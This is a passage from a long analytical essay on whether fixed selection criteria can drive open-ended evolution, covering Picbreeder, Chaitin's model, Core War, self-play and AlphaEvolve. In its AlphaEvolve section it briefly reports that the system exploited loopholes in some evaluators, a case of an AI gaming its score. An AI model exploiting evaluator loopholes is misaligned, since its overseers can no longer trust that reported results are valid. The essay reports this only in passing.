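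But the distinction they draw is between a target and a selection criterion. Novelty search has no target, and its selection criterion is completely fixed. Its success therefore counts against rewarding closeness to a target, and it supports the view that a fixed criterion can produce things its designer did not specify. Lehman and Stanley note that novelty search resembles natural selection under frequency dependence, where a rare variant can do well because it is rare, although they say there is no evidence that evolution explicitly searches for novelty.

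### Breeding pictures without a plan

Stanley became suspicious of objectives while using Picbreeder, a website he and his students had built for breeding pictures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019), the site showed users 15 pictures, and when they picked one, it displayed 15 mutated versions of it. In 2007 Stanley began with a picture that looked like an alien's face. After several rounds the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels, so he kept going and bred a sports car. He told Jim O'Shaughnessy in *The Trap of the Objective* that he would never have chosen the face if he had wanted a car.

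A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the brightness of every point from its position. Users could publish their pictures for others to develop further. One line of descent led to a skull in 74 generations, through pictures that resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to evolve six of these pictures again, this time with each picture as the goal. They used the same kind of network and the same NEAT software, but replaced the human users with an automatic score for similarity to the target. The population was ten times larger than on Picbreeder, and each run lasted up to 30,000 generations.

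| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Even the successful runs produced needlessly complicated networks. The original crescent needed seven connections, while the new networks averaged 26. Woolley and Stanley explain that the similarity score rewards small local corrections, so evolution builds the picture piece by piece. They suspect such networks would be harder to improve later, but did not test this.

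Woolley and Stanley answer the objection that they chose a poor measure of similarity by arguing that a better one would have made matters worse. The ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations, so an accurate measure of similarity to an eye would have given them very low scores. This is a convincing argument against comparing each picture with the finished one more precisely. It does not rule out a score based on something else, such as whether a picture has the symmetry that an eye will later need, though only someone who already knew which steps led to the eye could have designed such a score.

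A more serious problem is that Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after Picbreeder had produced them. Users had published thousands of pictures, any of which might have turned out to be interesting, and getting one particular picture again is much harder than getting some interesting picture. For example, the simple pattern took only one generation on Picbreeder because it was one of the random pictures the site started with, and nobody had been trying to produce it. Woolley and Stanley themselves say users would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch. The experiment therefore shows how poor a guide a similarity score can be, even to pictures the same software is known to be able to produce, but it doesn't show that people without a target would have reached these six pictures more often.

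Having a target only partly explains the failure, because a score that fails with one search method can work with another. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which gradient descent reproduced Picbreeder images well, using a network whose layout the researchers had fixed in advance. Gradient descent also follows a similarity score, but it adjusts all the network's connections together.

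### Replacing Picbreeder's users with AI models

Picbreeder had no overall target, but its human users could recognise a face or a butterfly and wanted to see more. To find out what the users contributed, Earle and colleagues rebuilt the system and had vision-language models, which can interpret both pictures and text, choose the pictures instead. In each session, a model started from random pictures or from one published in another session. It selected parents for 20 generations, then published a picture with a title. The researchers told the models how the system worked but not what to make. Most experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each run lasted 2,000 sessions.

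The researchers measured how well the published pictures matched the names of 1,824 common things. They also measured how varied the pictures were, and how varied one-sentence captions of them were. Higher numbers are better:

| Who chose the pictures | Match to common things | Variety of pictures | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model with its usual instructions | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
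| Model with 1,000 assigned personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With its usual instructions, the model produced more recognisable pictures than random choice did, but hardly more variety. It often published dozens of slight variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. People took bigger leaps between forms. One human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and a car, while a similar line bred by the model went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and a car.

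Earle and colleagues tried several ways to get more varied pictures from the model. Replacing a quarter of its selections with random actions increased variety without making the pictures less recognisable, but replacing more than a quarter did make them less recognisable. A longer memory didn't reliably help. When the model was given its last ten steps, several runs filled up with nearly identical pictures of soda cans seen from above. Giving each session one of 1,000 personalities produced the most variety, and the captions were slightly more varied than those of the human pictures. But 10 to 20% of the pictures in these runs were dense patterns that nobody could interpret. The variety of the captions probably reflects the many ways to describe a meaningless pattern as much as any variety of subject.

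These results suggest that removing the target is not enough to make a search creative. The models had no target either, and they mostly repeated themselves. A later model might do better, although the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro in these tests. Stanley could fairly answer that he has never recommended searching aimlessly. He told O'Shaughnessy that people draw on everything they have experienced when they judge something interesting, so their choices are the opposite of random.

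If so, Picbreeder is a poor model of natural selection. Its users chose pictures because they saw something promising in them, but nothing in nature picks out promising animals. Whether a flatworm survives and reproduces doesn't depend on what its descendants might become.

### The flatworm and the intelligence test

Stanley's flatworm example is an argument against selecting for intelligence directly, the shortcut that Shulman and Bostrom suggested. Our distant ancestors resembled flatworms. They were not especially clever, but their bodies had matching left and right sides. Insects, octopuses and vertebrates inherited this body plan from a common ancestor that, according to *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, lived about 600 million years ago. Stanley told Quanta Magazine that this symmetry has no obvious connection with intelligence, "let alone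 with Shakespeare", but turned out to matter for both.

An engineer who tested all the animals alive at the time and let only the cleverest breed would have had no reason to give extra points for a two-sided body. If some round, jellyfish-like animal had done slightly better on her test, she would have discarded the ancestors of every animal that now has a large brain. The flatworm might have passed, because animals with a front end can gather their senses and nerves there, which may have made even the earliest ones relatively good at finding food. But the engineer could not have counted on this, and the same problem would arise at every later step whose usefulness for intelligence was not yet visible.

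The argument works well against rewarding intelligence, but it doesn't work against rewarding reproduction. Natural selection had the same criterion then as now, and the two-sided animals left enough descendants to give rise to us, whatever their bodies were good for at the time. The flatworm is therefore a stepping stone that a fixed criterion preserved.

Lehman and Stanley come close to saying this themselves. They write that evolution explores many ways of life while optimising reproduction, which is "largely orthogonal" (unrelated) to what makes its discoveries interesting. A test of intelligence, by contrast, would eliminate every animal that scored badly, however well it lived. But selection for reproduction doesn't ensure that intelligence will evolve, and most lineages have never evolved large brains. An engineer who wanted a brain and copied nature's criterion might still have only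 bacteria after four billion years.

Stanley could still say that selection merely tolerated the flatworm and that something else explains the growth of complexity. Lehman and Stanley call this view growing but controversial, and cite biologists who hold it. Stephen Jay Gould argued that life began near the minimum complexity a cell needs to reproduce. Random changes could not take it much lower, so the most complex organisms would tend to become more complex over time even if selection never favoured complexity. Others argue that strong selection can prevent innovation, because some improvements require steps that are harmful at first, like the mutation that preceded EQU in one Avida population.

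Gould's argument may well explain why the upper limit of complexity rose, but it is much worse at explaining why complex organs work. Random additions to an eye usually impair vision, so selection, whose criterion is reproduction, has to remove the animals that inherit them. It is harder to say how much selection contributed to the two-sided body, because nobody can revive the first animals that had one and let them compete with their rivals, as Lenski's team does with bacteria.

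### Combining novelty with quality

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution after finding one. Once a slow robot has reached the exit, a faster robot that stops there earns no extra reward, because novelty is measured by where a robot stops. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward both novelty and quality.

Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a method that can optimize several scores at once. Lehman and Stanley report that searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, while searching for both novelty and closeness to the exit found more exact ones. The better choice therefore depends on whether the user needs a rough solution quickly or can wait for a precise one.

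Lehman and Stanley later developed a method in which variants compete only with others that behave similarly. For the maze, one could divide the floor into squares and keep the fastest robot to reach each square. The fastest robot to reach a square fifteen metres south would survive without having to compete with the robots in the dead end near the exit. Its descendants could then move on to the next square. Each contest has a fixed criterion, speed, but no single ranking decides which robots survive, so a deceptive score can do much less harm.

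This approach, known as quality-diversity search, has had several successes. Cully's team used it to find the six-legged robot's gaits, including the one on its elbows. Earle and colleagues cite a study in which it also re-evolved Picbreeder images better than selection for similarity alone did.

Go-Explore, a program by Stanley, Lehman and three colleagues at Uber, used a similar idea to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to collect keys and cross many rooms. Standard learning programs had failed at it because points are so rare. According to Quanta Magazine, whenever Go-Explore reached a new combination of location and possessions, it stored the moves that had led there. It then returned to a stored situation, tried random moves, and stored any new situations it found. If it found a faster route to a situation, it replaced the old one. It beat the human world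 record without any reward for picking up keys or getting closer to the end. Replaying stored moves works well in a game that responds the same way every time, but would be less reliable for a robot in a real building.

Natural selection also combines variety with local competition. Worms don't compete with whales, and the early two-sided animals had to compete only with animals that lived in much the same way. This seems a better description than Lehman and Stanley's, in which evolution is a passive search for novelty and reproduction is a minimum requirement. Their description leaves out that selection also favours some fertile organisms over others, as it did the tall plants.

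An engineer who divides a maze into squares also fixes how many kinds of robot there can be. Once fast robots have reached every square, later robots can only be faster. Organisms have no fixed set of niches, because they create new ones for each other. Lenski's bacteria, for example, released acetate, and another lineage began to live on it.

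## Whether a fixed criterion runs out of new things to reward

Some selection criteria have a built-in limit, like the fixed number of squares in the divided maze, and others have none.

Suppose a program scores strings of 20 binary digits by how many digits match a given string. Selection can raise the score to 20, but after that it can only weed out harmful mutations. A criterion like this is satisfiable, because some variant can meet it completely. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms also faced a satisfiable criterion, since no organism could do better than one born with all 20 connections. A criterion is inexhaustible if a better variant is always possible, whatever has evolved so far. Rewarding whoever names the larger whole number is an inexhaustible criterion, because adding one to any number gives a larger one.

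If a fixed criterion rewarded larger numbers, a process that kept adding one to a number would improve forever without being creative. To drive an open-ended process, a fixed criterion must keep rewarding new kinds of things. It might do so because the task is too hard for any single method, or because each success changes what the next one requires.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

Chaitin (2010), in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, models evolution with a single mutating computer program. The program outputs a whole number, and its fitness is the size of that number. Chaitin chose this task because there is no limit to the ingenuity it can use. Someone trying to write the largest possible number in a few symbols soon moves from nines to powers, then to towers of powers, then to stronger notations.

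A mutation in this model is also a program, which takes the current organism as input and outputs a changed one. A mutation n bits long has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, so shorter mutations are more likely, however much they change the organism. If the new organism computes a larger number than the old one, the new organism replaces it.

Chaitin measures progress with a version of the Busy Beaver function:

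BB(N) = the largest whole number that any program of at most N bits can output.

This number exists for every N because there are only finitely many programs of that length. But no program can calculate it for every N. If one could, someone could give it a value of N and add an instruction to increase the answer by one. Writing down N takes few bits (a million takes only 20), so for a large enough N the whole program would be shorter than N bits. But it would output BB(N) + 1, which contradicts the definition of BB(N). The function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

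Chaitin compares how many mutations it takes to reach a fitness of about BB(N). The figures leave out constant factors and some slowly growing ones:

| How mutations arise | Mutations tried | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2ᴺ | about 10³⁰ |
| Cumulative random evolution | N² | 10,000 |
| Intelligent design | N | 100 |

Exhaustive search makes no use of the current organism and succeeds only when a mutation writes a whole new program of the right kind. Chaitin uses "intelligent design" to mean that he picks the mutations himself. His method uses a number called Ω, the probability that a program made of random bits will eventually stop. Anyone who knew the first N binary digits of Ω could calculate a number close to BB(N).

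Each organism in the proof contains an estimate of Ω that is slightly too low. It searches for programs that stop, adds up their probabilities until the total reaches its estimate, and outputs how many programs this took. A higher estimate therefore gives a larger number. But if the estimate is higher than Ω, the total never reaches it, and the organism runs forever without outputting a number.

Chaitin tries to raise the estimate of Ω by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. If Ω were 0.7, the first step would raise a simplified organism's estimate from 0 to 0.5. The second would raise it to 0.75, which is too high, so that mutant would fail. The next two would raise it to 0.625 and then 0.6875. Each attempt settles one more binary digit, so N digits take N attempts.

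Random evolution can use the same steps. A mutation that adds 1/2ᵏ is short, because it only has to specify k, and it occurs about once in every k attempts. Waiting for the first N of these mutations to occur in order takes about 1 + 2 + … + N attempts, or roughly N²/2. Mutations that occur out of order do no harm, and the organism keeps every improvement. Chaitin has proved that random evolution is at least this fast, but not that it must be slower than when he chooses the mutations himself.

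The criterion never runs out of new things to reward, because Ω has infinitely many digits and no finite program can generate them all. A one-sentence rule can therefore keep rewarding discoveries that no fixed method could supply, so satisfying it is much harder than adding one.

The evolution in the proof is less impressive. Chaitin points out that the organism's working code stays the same and only the digits stored in it change. He therefore built a second model, in which programs calculate functions and those with faster-growing functions are fitter. The programs can do little except add one and repeat instructions in loops. Doubling a number takes one loop, and raising 2 to a power takes a loop inside another loop. Each additional level of nesting allows a function that outgrows every function with fewer levels, so a mutation that adds a level always succeeds, and the nesting deepens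 without limit. The programs' structure does grow, but the same mutation, repeated, can add every level, so the model again comes close to just adding one.

### The oracle and the limits of computation

The main objection to Chaitin's model is that no computer could run it. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A mutant program that has been running for a year may be about to output an enormous number, or it may run forever. Chaitin assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a program will stop. The model uses it to compare organisms and to discard mutations that would never finish. He thinks a proof may properly exploit the oracle for organisms, but he calls exploiting the oracle for mutations "questionable".

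This is a serious objection because the oracle supplies the discoveries. In the design version, each of its answers reveals one digit of Ω, and Chaitin acknowledges that the organism's "inspiration" ultimately comes from it. Nature has no such oracle. Selection doesn't need one, because an animal breeds or fails to breed within its lifetime, but selection also provides no information about events that would take forever to check. Chaitin proves that a fixed criterion can be inexhaustible in a demanding sense, but not that any physical process could meet it as quickly as his organisms do.

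To make Chaitin's model computable, Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, replaced the number-naming task with a grid of zeros and ones, scored by how many squares differ from a target grid. Mutations that favoured simple patterns reached structured targets in fewer attempts than uniformly random ones did, though this count leaves out calculating the mutations' probabilities, the step that takes the most computation. Evolution in this version stops once the grids match, whereas in Chaitin's task there is always a larger number to name.

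A criterion can be inexhaustible without an oracle. Programs in Chaitin's loop language always stop, so with enough time a computer could run any two of them and see which outputs the larger number. Such a contest would also have no end, but it would lack the Busy Beaver function's guarantee that no fixed method can keep up.

A theorem by Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, suggests that this difference matters. They call a system open-ended if, for every time t, its complexity is greater at some later time than at t. If complexity means the length of the shortest description, a program that lists all the whole numbers counts as open-ended, because long random-looking numbers have no short description. To exclude such programs, they use measures on which a string of coin tosses counts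 as simple however long it is, because it has no structure. Their strong version of open-endedness also requires that complexity never fall far below a level it has reached.

If a system repeatedly adapts to a changing environment, and its adapted states are open-ended in the strong sense, no algorithm can list the times at which it is adapted, or even infinitely many of them. The idea of the proof is that an algorithm for finding the i-th adapted state would also provide a description of that state: run the algorithm and stop at number i. For some values of i, the digits look random and add no structure, so all the structure must come from the algorithm, which stays the same size. Complexity would therefore keep dropping back to a low level, which the strong version rules out.

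Their later paper with Kiani summarises the result as showing that no decidable system with computable dynamics can be open-ended in this sense. Such a limit would apply equally to programs with and without objectives, since novelty search is as computable as selection for closeness to an exit. It therefore gives no reason to prefer either kind. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil give a version of Chaitin's system as their example of strong open-endedness, and it has a fixed criterion and cannot run on a computer. The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible states, which no computer or planet has.

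### Rivals that change the task

Beating a particular opponent is a task that can be completed, but if each winner becomes the next opponent, the same rule produces a new task every time. This happens in coevolution, where each population is part of the environment that selects the other. For example, faster foxes create selection for faster rabbits, which then create selection for even faster foxes.

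Organisms can also change the task by making niches, as Lenski's bacteria did by releasing acetate. The biologist Michael Hochberg and his co-authors, cited by Packard and colleagues, distinguish performance innovations, which make an organism more efficient at what it already does, from niche innovations, which allow it to live in a new way and may open opportunities for many descendants. Growing faster on glucose is a performance innovation, and feeding on citrate is a niche innovation. An endless arms race could consist entirely of performance innovations, so it would not necessarily be open-ended.

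*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied an arms race in Core War, a 1984 game in which players write programs called warriors. The warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, typically 8,000 cells holding one instruction each. A warrior can overwrite any cell, so it can kill a rival by planting an instruction that crashes it. The paper is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name to describe species that must keep adapting because their rivals do.

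A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and mutated the warriors, and a fixed formula scored them. In a battle between N warriors, the formula distributes N points at a constant rate over the battle, split equally among the warriors still running. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor receives 1.5 points and the loser 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors separately against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3% of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw, but the average evolved warrior could do so against only 27.9%. Most were specialists adapted to one opponent.

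The researchers then evolved a new warrior in each round against the champions of earlier rounds, and added the winner to the list of opponents. Across 96 such runs, later champions did better on average against 317 human-designed warriors they had not faced during evolution. One evolved warrior beat or drew with about 85% of them. The scoring formula never changed, but the growing list of opponents made it reward more general skill.

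Champions from separate runs also performed increasingly alike against the human warriors, although their code remained as different as before. The trend was weak, and at the observed rate complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. Even so, it suggests that the runs were moving towards one good all-round strategy rather than producing new ones indefinitely.

One likely reason is that each new champion changes the task less than the one before. In round 2 it is one of two opponents, but in round 100 it would be one of a hundred. The researchers could keep the task changing by dropping old champions, but then evolution tends to cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. When they kept ten earlier champions instead of one, the number of cycles fell by 77%.

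Natural evolution may avoid this dilemma because its arms races involve many populations that all keep evolving, while the old champions in Core War never change. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve together in one ecosystem. A species can also leave a contest by finding something else to eat, but a warrior can score only by outlasting other warriors in the same memory. Coevolution can keep a fixed rule from running out of tasks, but these results don't show that the tasks will stay interesting.

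### Worlds without a stated score

If a score eventually limits what evolves, removing it might help. Artificial-life researchers distinguish extrinsic evolution, in which the experimenter imposes the selection rule, from intrinsic evolution, in which selection arises from what happens inside the system.

*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes an artificial world intended to have no fitness function. The energy an organism must use rises steeply with the length of its genome, and doubling the length multiplies the main part of that amount by about 2.8. The program adjusts the strictness of its physical limits to keep between 70% and 90% of the population viable. It also restores archived genotypes when the population loses variety.

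Sharma counted a run as active if at least a tenth of genetic changes typically lasted more than 500 generations. Of 12 runs of 10,000 generations, seven stayed active after the external fitness score was removed. But the complexity of the organisms levelled off in all seven, at between 140 and 155 on a measure based on how far a computer can compress a description of them. This may be partly because longer genomes carried a steep penalty.

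Sharma then tested whether making niches would raise this ceiling. In ten runs, organisms could release a lasting chemical into their surroundings. In ten control runs, releasing the chemical used the same energy but had no effect on the surroundings. After 50,000 generations, the measures of complexity were the same in both groups. The organisms had changed their environment, but their behaviour did not respond to the change. Changing the surroundings helps only if it changes which variants do well, as the acetate from Lenski's bacteria did.

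Genesis still has a selection criterion. Its program compares organisms on energy efficiency, success in acquiring resources, and stability of interactions to choose which survive. It doesn't combine these into a single score, but an organism that does worse than another on all three is at a disadvantage. Sharma suspects that fixed physical laws may cause the ceiling, and proposes evolving whole worlds with different laws. Those worlds would reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain, which would bring back a fixed score at the level of worlds.

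In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google filled a computer's memory with random programs, each 64 bytes long in the version called BFF. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and separated them again. The programs could rewrite themselves and each other while they ran. Nothing scored them, and at the start none could copy itself. In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over the memory within 16,000 rounds.

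The takeover seemed to show that interaction between programs is a good way to discover self-copying. Researchers from the same team have since developed a test that detects self-copying programs as soon as they appear. With it, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, compared interaction with simply generating programs at random:

| Source of new programs | Average number tested before one could copy itself |
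|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 also made common | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can place the points for reading and writing exactly one program's length apart. The fastest method therefore depends on the researchers' knowledge of the language, and it also replaces whole programs at once. But when the researchers changed only about one byte in 200 at a time, using the same favourable mix, the search still needed only 1.9 million programs. Interaction evidently isn't a special source of invention in this system.

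But a program that can copy itself can spread only when programs interact, not when each mutates separately. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions that combined previously copied pieces in more than a limited number of layers. Self-copying programs still appeared, but they no longer took over. The first ones therefore arose more by chance than by evolution building on simpler functions, which is how EQU arose in Avida.

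Once programs copy themselves in a memory of fixed size, each copy overwrites something else, and programs that copy themselves more often or more reliably become more common. This is the criterion of natural selection, though nobody wrote it into the system. Removing the score eliminated the experimenter's target, but selection for reproduction began as soon as something could reproduce. It cannot begin before then. In SUBLEQ, another simple language that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried, self-copying programs are possible but none appeared.

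Giving agents their own goals does not remove selection either. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world of language-model agents that gather energy, reproduce and die. The agents receive no overall objective, but those that fail to get enough energy die. They can write texts that outlive them, and later agents can use or revise these texts, so earlier agents change the conditions for later ones. In the experiments, the agents developed cooperative norms, division of labour and branching families of texts. The models did not change during a run and already contained a great deal of human knowledge, so the results are better evidence about how culture accumulates than about how creativity starts.

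None of these worlds is a clear case of open-ended evolution without a selection criterion. They are better evidence that a criterion can be implicit. Stanley can still argue that an experimenter's target often does harm, but evolution can also level off without a target.

### Measuring open-endedness

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) proposed a way to measure whether a world has levelled off. It is based on "evolutionary activity", which tracks how long components such as genes or species persist. Researchers can filter out insignificant novelties by comparing the system with a neutral version in which components survive by chance.

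Bedau and colleagues classify systems by whether their adaptive activity is absent, bounded, or unbounded. An unbounded system must keep producing new components that persist, and either the number of components or their average accumulated activity must keep growing. The researchers found unbounded activity in the fossil record but knew of no artificial system that showed it.

The biologist and computer scientist Carlo Maley then set out to build one. *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* describes his series of toy models, the last of which passed the test. He called their success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measures. According to *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), one gap is that the activity statistics cannot show whether new traits build on earlier ones.

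Alastair Channon's artificial world Geb also passed a version of the test. Its agents select one another through their interactions, without a separate fitness function. Packard and colleagues report that the complexity of its most complex agents keeps rising as Channon enlarges the world and the agents' maximum size, but only logarithmically. Each doubling in scale adds about the same amount of complexity, so steady growth would require an exponentially growing world.

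A statistic covers only the kinds of things that someone has specified, so a researcher who counts genes will miss the first language. Tim Taylor's *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) addresses this problem by classifying novelties according to how much an observer must change the original description of the system to include them. Suppose a biologist describes plants by their height and leaf shape. A taller plant is an exploratory novelty, because the description already covers it. A plant with a new arrangement of familiar parts might be an expansive novelty, which requires a new description but no new concepts. The first plant to digest insects might be a transformational novelty, because the biologist now needs the concept of a plant that eats animals. Taylor says even exploratory novelty can be open-ended, because a fixed, finite set of possibilities may be immense.

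Later tools, such as the MODES toolbox, separately estimate a system's potential for change, novelty, complexity and ecological variety. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), MODES applies only to certain systems.

No measure can prove that a process is open-ended. One definition that Hughes and colleagues quote requires that, after any point in time, something new to the observer will eventually appear. However long a run has lasted, it might still stop producing novelty. A plateau cannot disprove open-endedness either. An observer who stopped watching Lenski's bacteria after 30,000 generations would have missed the evolution of citrate use.

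A finite system cannot produce endless novelty in the strict sense. A computer that follows fixed rules without outside input has a limited number of states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat itself. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that a system should run for longer without repeating than a system of its size would be expected to. To count as open-ended, part of a system must also innovate, which it can do only by interacting with another part.

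That limit may be too remote to matter. Even a single 64-byte program in BFF has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible forms, far more than any computer could try. The artificial worlds that levelled off still had untried possibilities, but they stopped finding new ones that their selection rules, stated or not, would favour.

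## What machines trained on fixed scores have produced

Most of the artificial worlds that levelled off began with simple programs and changed them at random. The AI systems that now solve open problems in mathematics begin with a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. When such a system discovers something, the discovery may therefore come partly from what people had already written and from their choice of problem, as well as from the fixed score used to train or guide the system.

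### One round of training

For a language model learning to solve mathematical problems, one common version of reinforcement learning works like this:

1. The model attempts the same problem eight times. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. A checking program compares each final answer with the correct one and scores it 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose two attempts succeed, so the average score is 0.25.
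3. The training algorithm subtracts the average from each score, which gives the two successes +0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each.
4. It adjusts the network slightly, so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successes and less likely to write what it wrote in the failures.

The scoring rule stays the same throughout training. As with relative fitness, each attempt is judged against the others. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU failed for the same reason. A model that wrote random words would fail all eight attempts nearly every time. Pretraining the model to predict human text avoids this problem because some of its attempts then succeed from the start.

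Automated program search also keeps whatever scores well, but it usually improves a population of programs and leaves the language model unchanged.

### Learning by self-play

A program can learn a game without human examples by playing against itself. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go this way from their rules. Its only reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Before each move, it used a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. The network then learned to predict the moves the search had favoured and the result of the game. The same network played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

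In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, simulated hiders gained a point whenever no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite score. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the boxes, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand. Then the seekers began to climb onto loose boxes and ride them across the floor to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers had not realised the simulation allowed. The hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

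As in Core War, earning the same reward required new skills when the opponents changed. People supplied the games and the simulated physics, but no examples of good play. Self-play is therefore clear evidence that a fixed score can lead to behaviour nobody anticipated. It is weaker evidence that the surprises will continue, since locking the boxes was the last of the six stages OpenAI reported.

### Evolving programs with AlphaEvolve

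In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to mutate programs. Its users write an evaluator, a program that scores each candidate. According to *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the evaluator stays fixed during a run while one block of code evolves.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In its usual mode, each program in the population is a search method. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds. Although this criterion stays the same throughout a run, methods that explore broadly may score best early on, and methods that make small, specialised refinements may score best later.

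One early success was a new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The score was the number of multiplications of single numbers needed to multiply two 4×4 matrices. The usual method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts that AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, it makes the number of steps for an N×N matrix grow roughly as N to the power 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. AlphaEvolve's version used complex numbers, and *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives one that doesn't need them. AlphaEvolve's method was new, though mathematicians had chosen the problem and worked on it for more than fifty years.

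Results like this were the exception. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that in a first trial on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

How much AlphaEvolve achieved often depended on its users. Georgiev and colleagues used it to search for small Nikodym sets, sets of points in a finite space that satisfy a condition about lines. Without hints, it found only fairly large ones. When the prompt stated how small a set was possible, it immediately did much better, and it eventually found several sets of about that size. In the Picbreeder experiments, a target picture had made the search worse. A target may have helped here because it was in the language model's instructions, while the score still measured only the size of the set. The model could use the mathematics it had learned to work toward the target.

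The choice of score also mattered. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, scoring the distances between them worked better than counting the pairs that touched, because it rewarded near misses. AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes in some evaluators. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

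Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that need only the right combination of standard ideas, which nobody had taken the time to find. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

### How much the later generations contribute

A search can raise its score while inventing little. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

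Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard method. With just 24 evaluations each, the tuned programs matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. In one case, the run had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning one of its earlier programs raised that program's score to 0.886.

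Much of the later evolution was therefore an inefficient way to adjust numbers. Edits that changed a program's structure were more likely than the average edit to improve its score, but most of the models' edits were of other kinds. Each run lasted only 100 rounds, whereas AlphaEvolve may use thousands of proposals from its language models, so a longer search might find more new structures. It might also repeat itself more, since the share of restored lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

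### The proofs of 2026

Some of the most important results of 2026 came from models that write proofs, without a separate program search for each problem. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. He conjectured that among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. No single set of points can refute this, because the conjecture is about what happens as n increases without limit, so it is hard to see what could have scored the model's partial progress. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models since 2024, so fixed scores probably helped form the model's skill, but mainly on other problems.

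People chose the conjecture, and the model had learned from human writing about mathematics, but it did more than look up an existing disproof. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the disproof's central technique to disprove another major conjecture. The technique had thus served as a stepping stone to a further result.

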